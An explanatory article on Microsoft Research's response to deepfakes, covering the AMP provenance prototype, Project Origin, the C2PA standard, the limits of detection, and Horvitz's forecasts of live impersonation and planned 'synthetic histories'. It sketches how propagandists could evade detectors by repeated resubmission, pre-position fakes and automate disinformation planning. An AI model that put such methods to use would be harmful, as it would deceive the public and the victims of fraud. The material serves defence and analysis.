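# Eric Horvitz and Microsoft Research on Deepfakes and Content Provenance

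## What is content provenance, and why did Microsoft prefer it to detecting fakes?

Content provenance is the origin and editing history of a photograph, recording or video. The term also covers the methods for attaching that history to a file so that anyone can check it. Interest in provenance grew with synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or modified), especially deepfakes, which convincingly show a person or event and which someone passes off as real. One response to deepfakes is to build detectors, programs that examine a file for signs of AI generation. With provenance, the maker of an authentic file vouches for it at publication, and viewers can check that claim later.

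Microsoft has worked on both provenance and detection but has long favored provenance. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, strongly influenced that choice. He directed Microsoft Research's laboratories when the work began in 2019 and had become the company's Chief Scientific Officer by September 2020. His team's methods contributed to the open technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe and others founded in February 2021.

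### A question at Davos

In early 2019, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Horvitz and the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfake videos of political leaders saying things they had never said. The director asked him, "What can we do?" Horvitz told the story on Microsoft's blog two years later. Soon after the meeting, he sketched an answer that combined a watermark to tag content, strong security, and a way to store and track legitimate edits. He then recruited colleagues from Microsoft Research, including signal-processing expert Henrique Malvar, security specialist Paul England, and Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa, who had led work on secure ledgers.

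He set them a goal that he called "glass-to-glass" authentication, meaning from the camera's glass to the glass of the viewer's screen. The pixels on the screen should properly represent the light that reached the camera, and the system would give each file a "pass" or a "fail". Deciding what should fail is difficult because newsrooms crop and colour-correct their pictures and websites compress them again, so a check that rejected every change would reject nearly everything.

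### The tools, applied to one photograph

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge. Before publication, the newspaper's software computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any bit changes. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), the paper that describes the team's prototype, uses a standard function, SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long regardless of the photograph's size. Anyone who later receives the picture can recompute the hash and compare it with the newspaper's original.

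The hash alone proves little, because a forger who alters the bridge can compute a new hash, so the newspaper also adds a digital signature. It keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and a reader's software uses the public key to check that the signature was made from that hash with the matching private key. Without the private key, a forger cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file. A certificate, from an authority that has checked the newspaper's identity, ties the public key to the newspaper's name. England and colleagues note that the signature establishes that nobody has altered the picture since signing, but it yields provenance only if the reader knows and trusts the signer.

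In practice the hash is stored in a manifest, the signed record of who made the picture, how they made it, and what edits were made. If someone strips the manifest from the file, the reader has nothing to check, but a watermark or a fingerprint can help recover it. A watermark is information hidden in the image as pixel changes too slight for people to notice but readable by a decoder. It may contain only an identification number for looking up the lost manifest. A fingerprint, or "soft" hash, adds nothing to the picture. Software computes it from a reduced version of the image, so that small changes don't affect it, and then searches a database for similar pictures.

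These definitions follow *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, January 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote. Young and colleagues also caution that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true. A reader can learn that the newspaper signed the photograph, but must still trust the newspaper about whether the bridge flooded on the date in the caption.

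### The case against detection

England and colleagues acknowledged that detection might help in the short term but thought it "destined to fail". They wrote that soon neither people nor algorithms would reliably tell fake media from real.

Microsoft nevertheless released a detector that same year. In *New steps to combat disinformation*, Burt and Horvitz (2020) announced Video Authenticator on 1 September, two months before the American presidential election. The program estimated the percentage chance that AI had manipulated a photograph or video, updating the estimate frame by frame for video. It detected the blending boundary, where a deepfake joins the surrounding picture, and faint fading or greyscale traces. Microsoft's researchers built it with one public dataset, FaceForensics++, and tested it on another, from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, but the announcement gave no accuracy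 figure. News outlets and political campaigns could get the tool only through a partner organisation, which was to explain its limits.

The announcement presented the tool as a stopgap. Burt and Horvitz wrote that deepfakes would inevitably beat conventional detection, and in the same post they introduced software for attaching hashes and certificates to media as the longer-term answer. The seam has since become a less reliable clue. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that newer AI editors regenerate the whole image even for a local change, so they leave no boundary to find.

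### How well people do

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab tested the prediction about human eyes with an online game. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of about 12,500 participants who played in the first eight days of August 2024. Each game showed 15 images drawn at random from a pool of about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images. Players were right in 62% of roughly 287,000 judgements. This was better than a coin toss but worse than the score of around 67% they would have got by answering "AI" every time, because about two-thirds of the images shown were AI-generated.

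Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The three images that misled the most players were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for one of them, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan with odd light and rotor blades that seemed frozen. Doubt about real pictures is therefore part of the problem, and getting better at spotting fakes would not fully solve it.

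Success rates vary with the choice of pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports 54% accuracy among 165 people shown portraits, for which he had kept only the most convincing AI outputs. A larger experiment, with more than 50,000 participants, found 76% accuracy on AI images and 74% on real ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. In both experiments, longer viewing was associated with better accuracy, but people scrolling through a feed are unlikely to look for long. Roca and colleagues also expect that people would score lower today than in their game, because generators have since improved. These scores are somewhat better than guessing, but too low for a newsroom to rely on.

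### Does the argument hold for algorithms?

In *On the Horizon*, Horvitz (2022) predicted that neither pattern recognition nor people would be able to recognise deepfakes reliably, because of how generative adversarial networks (GANs), the method behind deepfakes, are trained. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is itself a detector. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

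That conclusion is too strong even for GANs. The generator is trained to fool one particular discriminator, and a separate detector may catch something that this discriminator missed. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) describes regular patterns left by the processing steps inside a GAN, which show up as peaks when an analyst breaks the image down into spatial frequencies. Several detectors rely on these patterns, and some can use them to tell which GAN made an image.

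Most current image generators are not GANs. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. Their basic training rewards accurate noise removal and doesn't involve a detector. In the experiments of *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), detectors built for GANs failed on diffusion images. After retraining on diffusion images, they detected them almost perfectly and still worked on GAN images. The paper suggests that diffusion models may leave fewer traces than GANs, but *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports traces at low and medium frequencies as well as the high ones researchers already knew about.

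A more general argument does not depend on the training method. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved that if a generator's images have the same probability distribution as real images, no detector can do better than always naming the more common class. When real and generated images are equally common, their formula gives a best possible accuracy of ½(1 + d), where d measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The best possible detector is therefore right 95% of the time at d = 0.9, but only 55% at d = 0.1.

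A perfect generator would defeat every detector, but the theorem does not establish how close any actual generator has come to perfection. Aczel and colleagues trained diffusion models on 19 sets of images, each 32 pixels square, and their strongest detector was nearly perfect on most sets. Detection got easier at higher resolution. Small academic generators are a weak guide to commercial ones, but the result shows that abandoning GAN training does not by itself make fakes undetectable. Nor does it guarantee that they will stay detectable.

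Part of Horvitz's argument still holds, because the contest between deepfakes and detectors can take place after training instead of during it. Anyone with access to a detector can submit a deepfake, alter it slightly and try again until the detector's result changes, whatever kind of model produced the image.

### Detectors in use

Recent results depend heavily on the test. A November 2026 detector by Giakoumoglou and colleagues reached an average AUC of 97.4% on 14 generators it had not been trained on. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random photograph.

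Detectors have done much worse on pictures that have circulated as evidence. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news, fact-checking sites and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which weights fakes and photographs equally, so guessing scores 50%. They caught about 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 12% of the photographs. One detector that had averaged 95% on older benchmarks scored 61% here. The collection favours fakes that somebody had documented, so it is not a random sample of what circulates, but it is much closer to what a news editor has to judge than a set of images fresh from a generator.

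Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 24 systems in that test, at 79%. Such models can draw on knowledge of events as well as on pixels. Kimi K3, another general-purpose model, correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Knowledge of past events would not help with a picture of a bridge that flooded an hour ago. Hany Farid, a professor and forensic specialist who has built detection tools, said in July 2026 that deepfakes now evade them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

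Young and colleagues put the accuracy of Microsoft's proprietary detectors at roughly 95% when the generator is known and nobody is trying to deceive the detector, and they call even this figure speculation. For off-the-shelf detectors, they cite precision below 70%, from *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* by Yan, Li and colleagues (2024). Yan and colleagues made their test deliberately hard by keeping only AI images that two annotators had both mistaken for photographs, and almost all of the nine detectors made the same mistake. Because the two percentages come from different images, the gap between them doesn't measure how much better Microsoft's detectors are.

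Deliberate attacks lower detection accuracy further, though defenders can recover some of the loss. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers without access to a detector's inner workings succeeded 41% of the time, but the rate fell to 2% after the team trained the detector on the attack images. Young and colleagues expect this kind of protection to stop less sophisticated attacks but don't promise that it will stop new ones. They also advise giving access only to trusted partners, limiting queries, and withholding confidence scores like those Video Authenticator had displayed on every frame, because the scores help attackers work out how a detector behaves.

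Their deeper worry is that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors can do more damage, especially when it passes a fake as real. An editor who knows that a tool misses half of all fakes will keep checking the bridge photograph by other means. If the tool misses only one in a hundred, the editor may stop checking and publish that one as real. Even if each error does more harm, total harm could still fall as errors become rarer, and Young and colleagues offer no data on which effect is larger.

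Detection also does little to protect the owner of a genuine picture. A propagandist could use an image generator to make a near copy of the bridge photograph, then cast doubt on the original by showing that a detector correctly labels the copy as synthetic. Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against the claim that a real image is fake. This is probably the strongest reason for Microsoft's preference, since it would hold even if detectors became far more accurate.

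Provenance depends on the cooperation of whoever makes the file. Someone who runs an open-source generator at home can leave out both manifest and watermark, and their absence doesn't prove that a file is fake, because many authentic photographs have neither. Young and colleagues therefore treat detectors as a complement to provenance, most useful to forensic experts who know how the tools fail. They call detection the main defence against fakes from open-source or custom-built models that add no marks.

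## What did Horvitz predict in 2022, and how much of it has happened?

Before 2022, most deepfakes were single clips that someone posted and left to spread. Horvitz expected two more elaborate kinds to follow. An interactive deepfake impersonates someone in a live exchange, such as a video call. A compositional deepfake is a planned set of fakes combined with real and staged events. It is meant to make people believe a false account of those events, which he called a synthetic history.

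Horvitz raised both ideas on 3 May 2022, before he had settled on names for them. In *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions* (Horvitz, 2022), he warned a US Senate subcommittee about "interactive imposters" that could join teleconferences under a person's control, and about deepfakes interleaved with unfolding events. Later that year, *On the Horizon* described how each might work. The paper is a forecast without an experiment, and it gives no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score its accuracy exactly.

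### Impersonating someone live

An impostor on a video call has to fake a person's face, voice and conversation. For the face, Horvitz pointed to Face2Face, a 2016 research system that ran on an ordinary PC. It tracked one person's head pose, mouth and expression through a camera and reproduced them in real time on renderings of other people, including well-known politicians. Voice conversion puts one speaker's words in another person's voice. By 2018 researchers could also clone a voice from a few samples.

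The rendered face must move in time with the new voice. Neural voice puppetry, a 2020 method, works out a particular person's expressions from the audio and draws them. Horvitz put the time for the whole process at 5 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. A video frame lasts about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, so the process was already fast enough to keep up with the video.

Conversation is harder to fake if no human supplies the words. Speech recognition and a language model can produce a sensible reply, but a reply at the wrong moment would look odd. In a meeting of several people, the software has to estimate who is talking to whom and when the current speaker is about to let someone else talk. Horvitz had studied that problem with his colleague Dan Bohus more than a decade earlier.

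He described three degrees of control:

- **A human actor** does the talking and moving, and software changes the face and voice.
- **Automation** runs the impersonation alone. A basic version would greet people, nod or laugh when others did, and give a prepared answer to a trigger such as a call for a vote. Because no actor is needed, one operator could run many impersonations.
- **Automation with a human on standby** handles the routine parts and alerts the actor when the conversation becomes complicated or someone seems confused.

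Horvitz thought an attacker could swap a rendering of a participant into a meeting just long enough to vote for a proposal, without the others noticing. He also imagined attackers adding background events, such as an explosion that the fake person reacts to, or using a live fake to convince the public that a dead leader was still in command.

### Writing a synthetic history

The basic compositional plan in Horvitz's paper starts with two real events. A propagandist makes two deepfakes, dates them between those events, and then stages another event that completes the story.

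For example, officials might really inspect a dam on Monday, and a real flood might cover a bridge downstream on Friday. Over the weekend, a propagandist fakes a video of the officials discussing a deliberate release of water, dated Tuesday, and a recording of the order to release it, dated Thursday. The following week, hired actors pose as dam workers and protest against a cover-up. Anyone who checks will find that the inspection and the flood both happened, and the fakes appear to explain how one led to the other. Horvitz feared that people could believe such an explanation instead of the true one, which in this case might simply be rain.

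Horvitz expected propagandists to test a story on small groups, write different versions for different audiences, and then add fakes anywhere on the timeline in response to the reaction. Some operations would need to work only briefly. An attacker could cut power or communications to keep people from checking the facts, and give an innocent explanation for the outage.

Propagandists can also plant material before they know how they will use it, which Horvitz called pre-positioning. They upload several variants to obscure places, wait to see what happens, then delete the ones that don't fit events and publicise one that does. The surviving variant has a genuine early date, which makes it look like independent evidence.

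His example was the false claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were connected to bioweapons development. It appeared in an obscure spot on YouTube in November 2021, as part of a Russian television series. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, ten news sites that Russia controlled or strongly influenced simultaneously cited it as a known finding "from last year". Horvitz mentions no synthetic media in this case, so it illustrates the timing of a compositional deepfake but not the use of deepfakes.

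People planned that operation, but Horvitz thought software might one day plan others. He called the idea adversarial generative explanation. A user would enter a disinformation goal, recent events, a budget and a deadline. The software would generate false stories that fit the known events, use psychological models to simulate how an audience would respond, and search for the most persuasive version. It would output a plan listing which deepfakes to make, which events to stage and when to use each one. It might also find the single fake that would make an existing false story most plausible. Horvitz cited research on causal reasoning, commonsense inference and persuasion as possible components, but did not build the system.

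### Questions for the person on the screen

Horvitz's proposed defences include support for journalism, media-literacy teaching, provenance, watermarks, regulation, and monitoring of governments with a history of disinformation. Most of these would do little for an employee already on a call with an impostor. For that situation, he suggested authenticity challenges, which are live tests of knowledge or competence that the real person should pass. He also suggested that online meetings might need multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity.

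A challenge doesn't depend on visible flaws in the fake, but its value depends on the question. The person controlling the fake could research a colleague's job history or a recent project, and software with access to stolen emails might answer even faster. A secret agreed in advance, or a call back to a known number, would be harder to defeat. Recognising the voice is weak proof. Horvitz told the Senate that contestants at the 2018 DEF CON security conference had fooled an authentication system with voice impersonations.

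He also worried about the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. A government accused of an atrocity can say that the photographs of it are deepfakes, and the claim sounds more plausible when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. Horvitz testified that people were already dismissing real photographs and video this way, including images of atrocities.

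Horvitz cited evidence that warning people about manipulation in advance can make them more resistant to it. But a media-literacy lesson that teaches only suspicion could also help liars dismiss real evidence as fake (the liar's dividend), particularly since the pictures that misled players most in Microsoft's online game were real photographs. He therefore wanted teachers to cover false claims of fakery as well as fakes.

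### Live impersonation has arrived

Horvitz's prediction about interactive deepfakes has fared better. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these had been "futuristic capabilities" in 2022. The newer tools they cite include VASA-1, a 2024 research system that generates talking faces from audio in real time, and DeepFaceLive, free software for swapping faces during streams and video calls. DeepFaceLive matches Horvitz's first degree of control, in which a person acts behind someone else's face.

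Criminals are using this kind of technology, though the figures are rough. *GetReal Security broadens its real time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex*, a Biometric Update article about a security product, reports that attackers increasingly use real-time synthetic audio and video against finance teams, account-recovery procedures and recruiters. It also cites an IBM finding that 16% of data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025 involved AI, and that more than a third of those, or at least 5% of all breaches, were attributed to deepfake impersonation. Interactive deepfakes in Horvitz's sense may account for only some of these, because the figure doesn't separate live calls from recorded messages.

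There is less evidence for the automated versions he predicted. Young and colleagues wrote that advances in AI were "paving the way" for real-time exchanges with realistic representations of any individual, which suggests they did not think AI could fully do this yet. A fake that mostly listens and nods is also much easier to build than one that can answer a suspicious colleague's questions for an hour.

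Companies now sell detectors for these calls. Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available* describes one for Zoom, Webex and Microsoft Teams. Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy on synthetic audio, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. But if a large company screened 10,000 callers and one was an impostor, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 mistaken warnings and at most one correct one, so staff might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

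Microsoft planned to add deepfake warnings to Teams meetings in November 2026, according to Abdullahi's *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (2026). Outside vendors provide the detection software. Loupia's *Microsoft Teams va vous avertir si un deepfake participe à votre réunion* (2026) reports that each customer must choose a vendor and authorise it to analyse meetings. The vendor's software examines sound and video during the call, and Teams displays a warning if the software finds signs of manipulation. Jornal 24 Horas' *Microsoft Teams terá ferramenta contra deepfakes em reuniões* (2026) adds that Microsoft also planned a built-in check for participants who pose as executives or colleagues. These reports date from October, before the planned release, so they don't show whether the warnings reached customers on time.

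*That Teams caller claiming to be IT could soon trigger an AI scam warning* (Endicott, 2026) describes another planned Teams feature, which would analyse conversations in calls for signs of social engineering, meaning attempts to trick someone into handing over access or information. In principle, it could catch an impostor whose fake voice is flawless, or one who uses no AI. Microsoft has also planned a way for people to report suspected impersonation during or after a meeting. Its roadmap listed that feature as in development, with a release date of September 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

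These tools mostly rely on detection, which Horvitz expected to become unreliable. His paper also called for real-time provenance, so that participants could authenticate a live video feed as a reader can check a signed photograph. Until that is common, companies have to depend on detectors, their staff's judgement and checks made outside the call.

Legitimate software may also make live video harder to interpret. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* (2026) reports on an October 2026 filing for AI that replaces words according to the viewer's age, location or language. The system could remove pauses or profanity and adjust the speaker's lips to hide the change. A separate claim covers translation, with the original recording kept for reference. Microsoft presents the invention as a way to clean up and translate broadcasts, and it may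 never become a product. It isn't an interactive deepfake, since the speaker would be real, but two viewers could hear the same person say different things without knowing it. TechSpot found no commitment in the first claim to tell them.

### Synthetic histories are harder to find

Microsoft's own view of compositional deepfakes had changed little by January 2026. Young and colleagues, including Horvitz, still listed them among future trends and wrote that they "will surface".

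Two cases from 2022 each fit part of the pattern Horvitz predicted, but neither is a clear example. The laboratory story had an early planted claim, a real invasion and coordinated amplification, but Horvitz described no deepfake in it. During the same war, someone circulated a manipulated video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to call for surrender. The video was synthetic media tied to real events, but in his testimony, Horvitz presented it as a single video, without companion fakes or a staged event to support it.

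It would be difficult to prove that a campaign fits the whole definition. Investigators would have to show that several fakes belonged to one plan, that their dates were false or chosen in advance, and that somebody had deliberately connected them to real events. Propagandists also copy one another, so fakes that look coordinated may be the result of imitation. The prediction is also hard to refute, because investigators would not have recognised a very successful synthetic history. This is both a weakness in the prediction and a reason for caution.

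### Would better fakes persuade more people?

Horvitz argued that coordinated fakes could be more persuasive because people look for explanations that connect events. He cited research suggesting that people are more inclined to believe conspiracy theories when they think society is in crisis, and other work linking reliance on emotion to belief in fake news. These findings help explain why a synthetic history might appeal to people, but they don't measure how much more persuasive a set of deepfakes would be than the same story told in words.

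More realistic video may change less than Horvitz feared if propagandists mainly need distribution and an audience that wants to believe them. He acknowledged in his Senate testimony that adversaries had successfully interfered with elections and spread propaganda "without the sophisticated use of AI technologies". The laboratory claim also spread through a television series and a group of cooperative news sites.

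Even if a single fake is no more convincing than an ordinary lie, AI can make deception easier and more personal. Horvitz told the Senate about a 2018 study in which AI used people's online profiles and activity to tailor social-media posts to them, which made those people significantly more likely to click on malicious links. In a 2021 study, AI-written emails did significantly better than human-written ones. Both results concern text that gets someone to act once, so they support his warning about fraud more directly than his warning about history. A fraudster has to fool one employee for a few minutes, while a false account of a war or an election may have to survive weeks of scrutiny from reporters, unless it is meant to cause confusion for a single day.

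Researchers could test the compositional prediction more directly by giving separate groups the same false story as text, as one deepfake or as a coordinated set of fakes, then measuring what each group believed several weeks later.

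## How does the provenance system work, and how did it become a standard?

Provenance was one of the defences Horvitz recommended in 2022, and his colleagues had described a working prototype, AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance), more than two years earlier. AMP grew out of the work he started after Davos. It could authenticate photographs and documents, but much of its design deals with video, which is harder to sign and changes more on its way to the viewer.

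### One video, from newsroom to screen

Suppose the newspaper that photographed the flooded bridge also publishes a ten-minute video of it. In the process that England and colleagues set out in January 2020, the newspaper would take five steps:

1. It makes several copies of the video at different quality levels, for fast and slow connections.
2. It adds a watermark to each copy. The watermark contains an identification number, the address of the newspaper's own lookup service, and a signature.
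3. Its software divides each copy into chunks, hashes every chunk and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the newspaper signs.
4. It registers the manifest's hash and a copyright statement on a ledger, a shared record that members can add to but cannot secretly change. The ledger returns a signed receipt.
5. It uploads the manifest to a database and publishes the video.

When a reader presses play, the browser hashes the chunks as they arrive and uses the hashes to find the manifest in the database. It then checks the newspaper's signature and the ledger's receipt. If everything matches, the browser shows a mark (a green tick in the prototype). If it finds no valid manifest, it looks for the watermark and tries the newspaper's lookup service.

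When the prototype found no manifest, its icon stayed blank. England and colleagues expected most online media to lack manifests for years, so a warning on every unsigned video would have cast doubt on many honest ones.

The prototype could authenticate any YouTube video whose manifest someone had uploaded, without YouTube's help. Its browser extension had to download a second copy of the video, because the player did not fetch data in the fixed sizes the manifest used. The team also modified Microsoft's Edge browser to read manifests embedded in the video itself. They hoped this would become the normal method, but it required changes to media and browser standards.

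### Why video needs chunks

One hash of the whole file is enough for a photograph. If a video had only one hash, the browser would have to download the whole video before it could check anything, while most players start after a few seconds. Viewers also skip around, and players switch between quality levels as the connection changes, so the first minute may come from one file and the second from another. Separate hashes let the browser check each chunk as it arrives. In AMP's simplest scheme, a chunk was a fixed amount of data, such as 256 kilobytes.

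A long video produces a long list of hashes, and the browser would need the whole list before it could start. AMP's alternative was a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the chunk hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. The video stream then supplies the few neighbouring hashes that connect each chunk to the signed manifest. If the manifest held only the root, a video of 60 chunks would need at most six extra hashes per chunk.

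### Why re-encoding breaks a signature

The newspaper's video usually reaches the reader through a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of videos on servers close to viewers. It often re-encodes them, which means compressing them again to suit a particular screen or connection. The bridge looks the same afterwards, but the bits are different, so the hashes no longer match the ones the newspaper signed. Re-encoding can also discard the part of the file that holds the manifest.

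AMP let a cooperating network sign a new manifest for its re-encoded copy, with a pointer back to the newspaper's original. AMP did not check that the two videos showed the same thing. A dishonest company could sign a manifest for an unrelated clip and include a pointer to the newspaper's manifest, so the reader's software had to decide whether to trust the company that signed the copy.

The watermark was meant for distributors that did not cooperate. England and colleagues called it "fragile" because they tuned it to survive ordinary compression but disappear if someone replaced part of the picture or sound. Their evaluation measured only how much the watermark changed the soundtracks of four YouTube videos, and did not test either property. Average scores were between −0.74 and −1.51 on a scale from 0 (no distortion) to −4 (high distortion). The team reported no audible distortion in preliminary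 experiments, although −1 on that scale conventionally means a change that listeners can perceive but do not find annoying.

### What the ledger added

A signature identifies the signer. AMP's ledger was meant to also give outsiders a complete record of what a publisher had signed. It ran on the Confidential Consortium Framework, Microsoft's open-source software for ledgers that several organisations govern together. Members could vote on who could use the ledger and on changes to its code. The software ran inside protected hardware, so members could rent servers from a cloud company without exposing the ledger's private data to that company.

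The ledger held neither the video nor the full manifest. Nobody could delete an entry, so a newspaper that withdrew its bridge video would add a revocation to the ledger, and the database would drop the manifest. The database needed less protection because if someone altered a manifest there, its hash would no longer match the receipt, and a browser could detect the mismatch without contacting the ledger.

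### Could it handle the whole web?

England and colleagues expected up to a billion new ledger entries a day, an average of about 11,575 a second. In their test, seven servers in one region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, recorded 30,013 entries a second with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. That rate is about 2.6 times the expected average, which leaves some room for busy hours. Seven servers split between the eastern United States and western Europe recorded 30,500 entries a second, but the average delay rose to 248 milliseconds.

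Their storage estimate is less convincing. They assumed that 10,000 publishers would each upload 100 ten-minute clips a day, and that each clip would have 60 chunks of ten seconds. This gives about 22 billion chunks a year. The index needs 64 bytes for each one, half of them for the hash:

22 billion × 64 bytes ≈ 1.4 terabytes

England and colleagues concluded that one cloud machine could hold the index. But they assumed that delivery networks would make 99 more versions of every clip, which raises the total to 2.2 trillion chunks a year and the index to about 140 terabytes. The index must include these versions because most viewers would receive a re-encoded one and their browsers would look up its hashes. One machine would probably not be enough. The team had already explained how to divide the index among several machines, so the mistake affects the system's cost more than its feasibility.

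### Project Origin

AMP was useful only if publishers signed their work. Horvitz wrote on Microsoft's blog that his team had built relationships with CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times through a working group on AI and media integrity. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, media organisations and researchers, hosted the group. He also found strong interest at the BBC, and all three organisations were already thinking about provenance.

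The four organisations combined their work as Project Origin. *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, a joint paper by Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues for the 2020 IBC broadcasting conference, describes the project. Many of the discussions that connected the organisations came from Partnership on AI events, particularly a London meeting in May 2019.

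Microsoft contributed AMP. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada had a joint provenance project, for which the BBC had built a browser extension that compared the sound playing in the browser with an audio fingerprint of the original. The New York Times brought user research from its News Provenance Project, which had found that familiar details such as the date, place, source and related photographs built more trust than descriptions of an unfamiliar technical process.

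Accounts differ on when Origin began. BBC pages give 2018 and 2019, while Horvitz wrote that the four partners "stood up" the project in 2020. The name was in use by 5 December 2019, when DW's *DG7 launch project against disinformation* (2019) credited Project Origin to CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and the BBC, without mentioning Microsoft. England and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that they were still forming a partnership with media organisations. Most likely, the broadcasters and the newspaper started first, and Horvitz was giving the date of the four-way partnership.

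In their conference paper, Aythora and colleagues presented prototypes, including the two browser extensions and the modified Edge, and a plan for combining them. They did not report a public trial of the combined system. They wanted the system to show one of three signals: positive for authenticated media, negative for malicious alterations, and neutral for media it could not classify as either. They expected neutral to be the most common at first.

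They also tried to keep the system from favouring large publishers. A small newsroom could create manifests in AMP's cloud service, or run the tools itself if it did not want to upload its footage. If naming a reporter would endanger them, a recognised organisation could vouch for the material without giving details.

### From Origin to C2PA

Origin tracked media from publication to the viewer's screen and relied on the publisher to vouch for everything that happened earlier. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe led, was working on those earlier stages, from capture to editing. The New York Times belonged to both efforts. By the time of the conference paper, people from both were discussing a single open standard that would cover all of these stages.

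On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic launched C2PA to write the standard. Advanced Television's *BBC joins tech coalition for info verification* (2021) lists these six as founding members, so neither The New York Times nor CBC/Radio-Canada was a founder. The two older projects continued alongside C2PA. Origin later became the Media Provenance Committee of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which develops technical standards for news. According to IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*, the committee's work includes a list of verified publishers for use with C2PA, and the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Agence France-Presse are among those involved.

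### What C2PA kept from AMP

A C2PA manifest has three main parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about a file, such as the camera model, the time of capture or an edit. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the signature covers the claim. If someone changes the capture time on the bridge photograph, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the signed claim. Halford, a BBC architect, explains the draft standard in *Fighting misinformation* and notes that one assertion is compulsory, the hash that ties the manifest to its file.

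The pointers that AMP used for re-encoded videos became a general way to record editing. When the picture desk crops the photograph, its software adds a new manifest that lists the camera's original as an "ingredient". A reader's software starts with the newest manifest and can follow the ingredients back to the camera. A manifest for a video assembled from five clips can list all five as ingredients.

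Other parts of AMP also survive in C2PA, though several were already common elsewhere. C2PA (2025) deliberately chose established technologies, including X.509 certificates and CBOR, a compact data format that AMP had also used. It recommends that software makers use SHA-256, the same hash function as AMP. It also allows separate hashes for parts of a large video and supports watermarks and fingerprints as a backup. C2PA expects groups such as news broadcasters to run their own connected databases of manifests, and considers a single central database unlikely.

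### What C2PA changed

C2PA normally embeds the manifest in the file, as AMP's designers had hoped to do eventually. Adding a manifest changes the file and therefore its hash, so C2PA leaves the manifest out of the calculation. C2PA's designers considered listing the parts of the file to include, but found that an attacker could then add material outside the list and alter the picture without changing the hash. The standard therefore lists the parts to exclude and hashes everything else.

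C2PA's largest departure from AMP is that it does not require a ledger. In the first version of its specification, C2PA aimed to allow cloud storage without requiring it, and based trust on the signer's identity. Its implementation guidance mentions a ledger only as one possible way to protect a database of manifests. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* confirm that Content Credentials can work with blockchains but neither require nor directly use them. However, C2PA (2024) listed a task force on ledgers among its work outside the core specification.

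Without a ledger receipt, the reader needs other evidence of when someone signed a file. C2PA recommends a time stamp from a trusted service, which also lets software accept a signature after the signer's certificate has expired. An offline camera can sign the bridge photograph at once, and other software can add the time stamp later. C2PA is easier to adopt because a photographer doesn't have to join a consortium or register each picture, but it lacks the single auditable history that AMP's ledger would have offered.

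C2PA also moved away from the "pass" or "fail" that Horvitz had originally asked for. Microsoft's *Project Origin* page illustrates the earlier idea with green and red seals that show viewers whether someone has tampered with a file. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging provenance as good or bad. Software should check only whether the record is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering. People can then judge the provenance for themselves.

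Creators also have more control over the record. They can sign under a pseudonym and leave out information such as their location. When someone uses a file as an ingredient, they can remove some earlier assertions, but the new claim must record the removal. They cannot remove the list of edits, because readers need it to understand the file's history.

### Who uses it

In February 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google announced support for Content Credentials within the same week. In *Together*, an essay published on 9 February, Horvitz (2024) compared a credential to a wax seal on an envelope, which shows where a letter came from and that nobody has opened it. He wrote that C2PA included nearly 100 companies, within a wider group of more than 2,000 organisations. A month later, in *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, Marcus (2024) reported that Google had joined C2PA's steering committee,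 while Meta was still assessing how to use the standard on its platforms.

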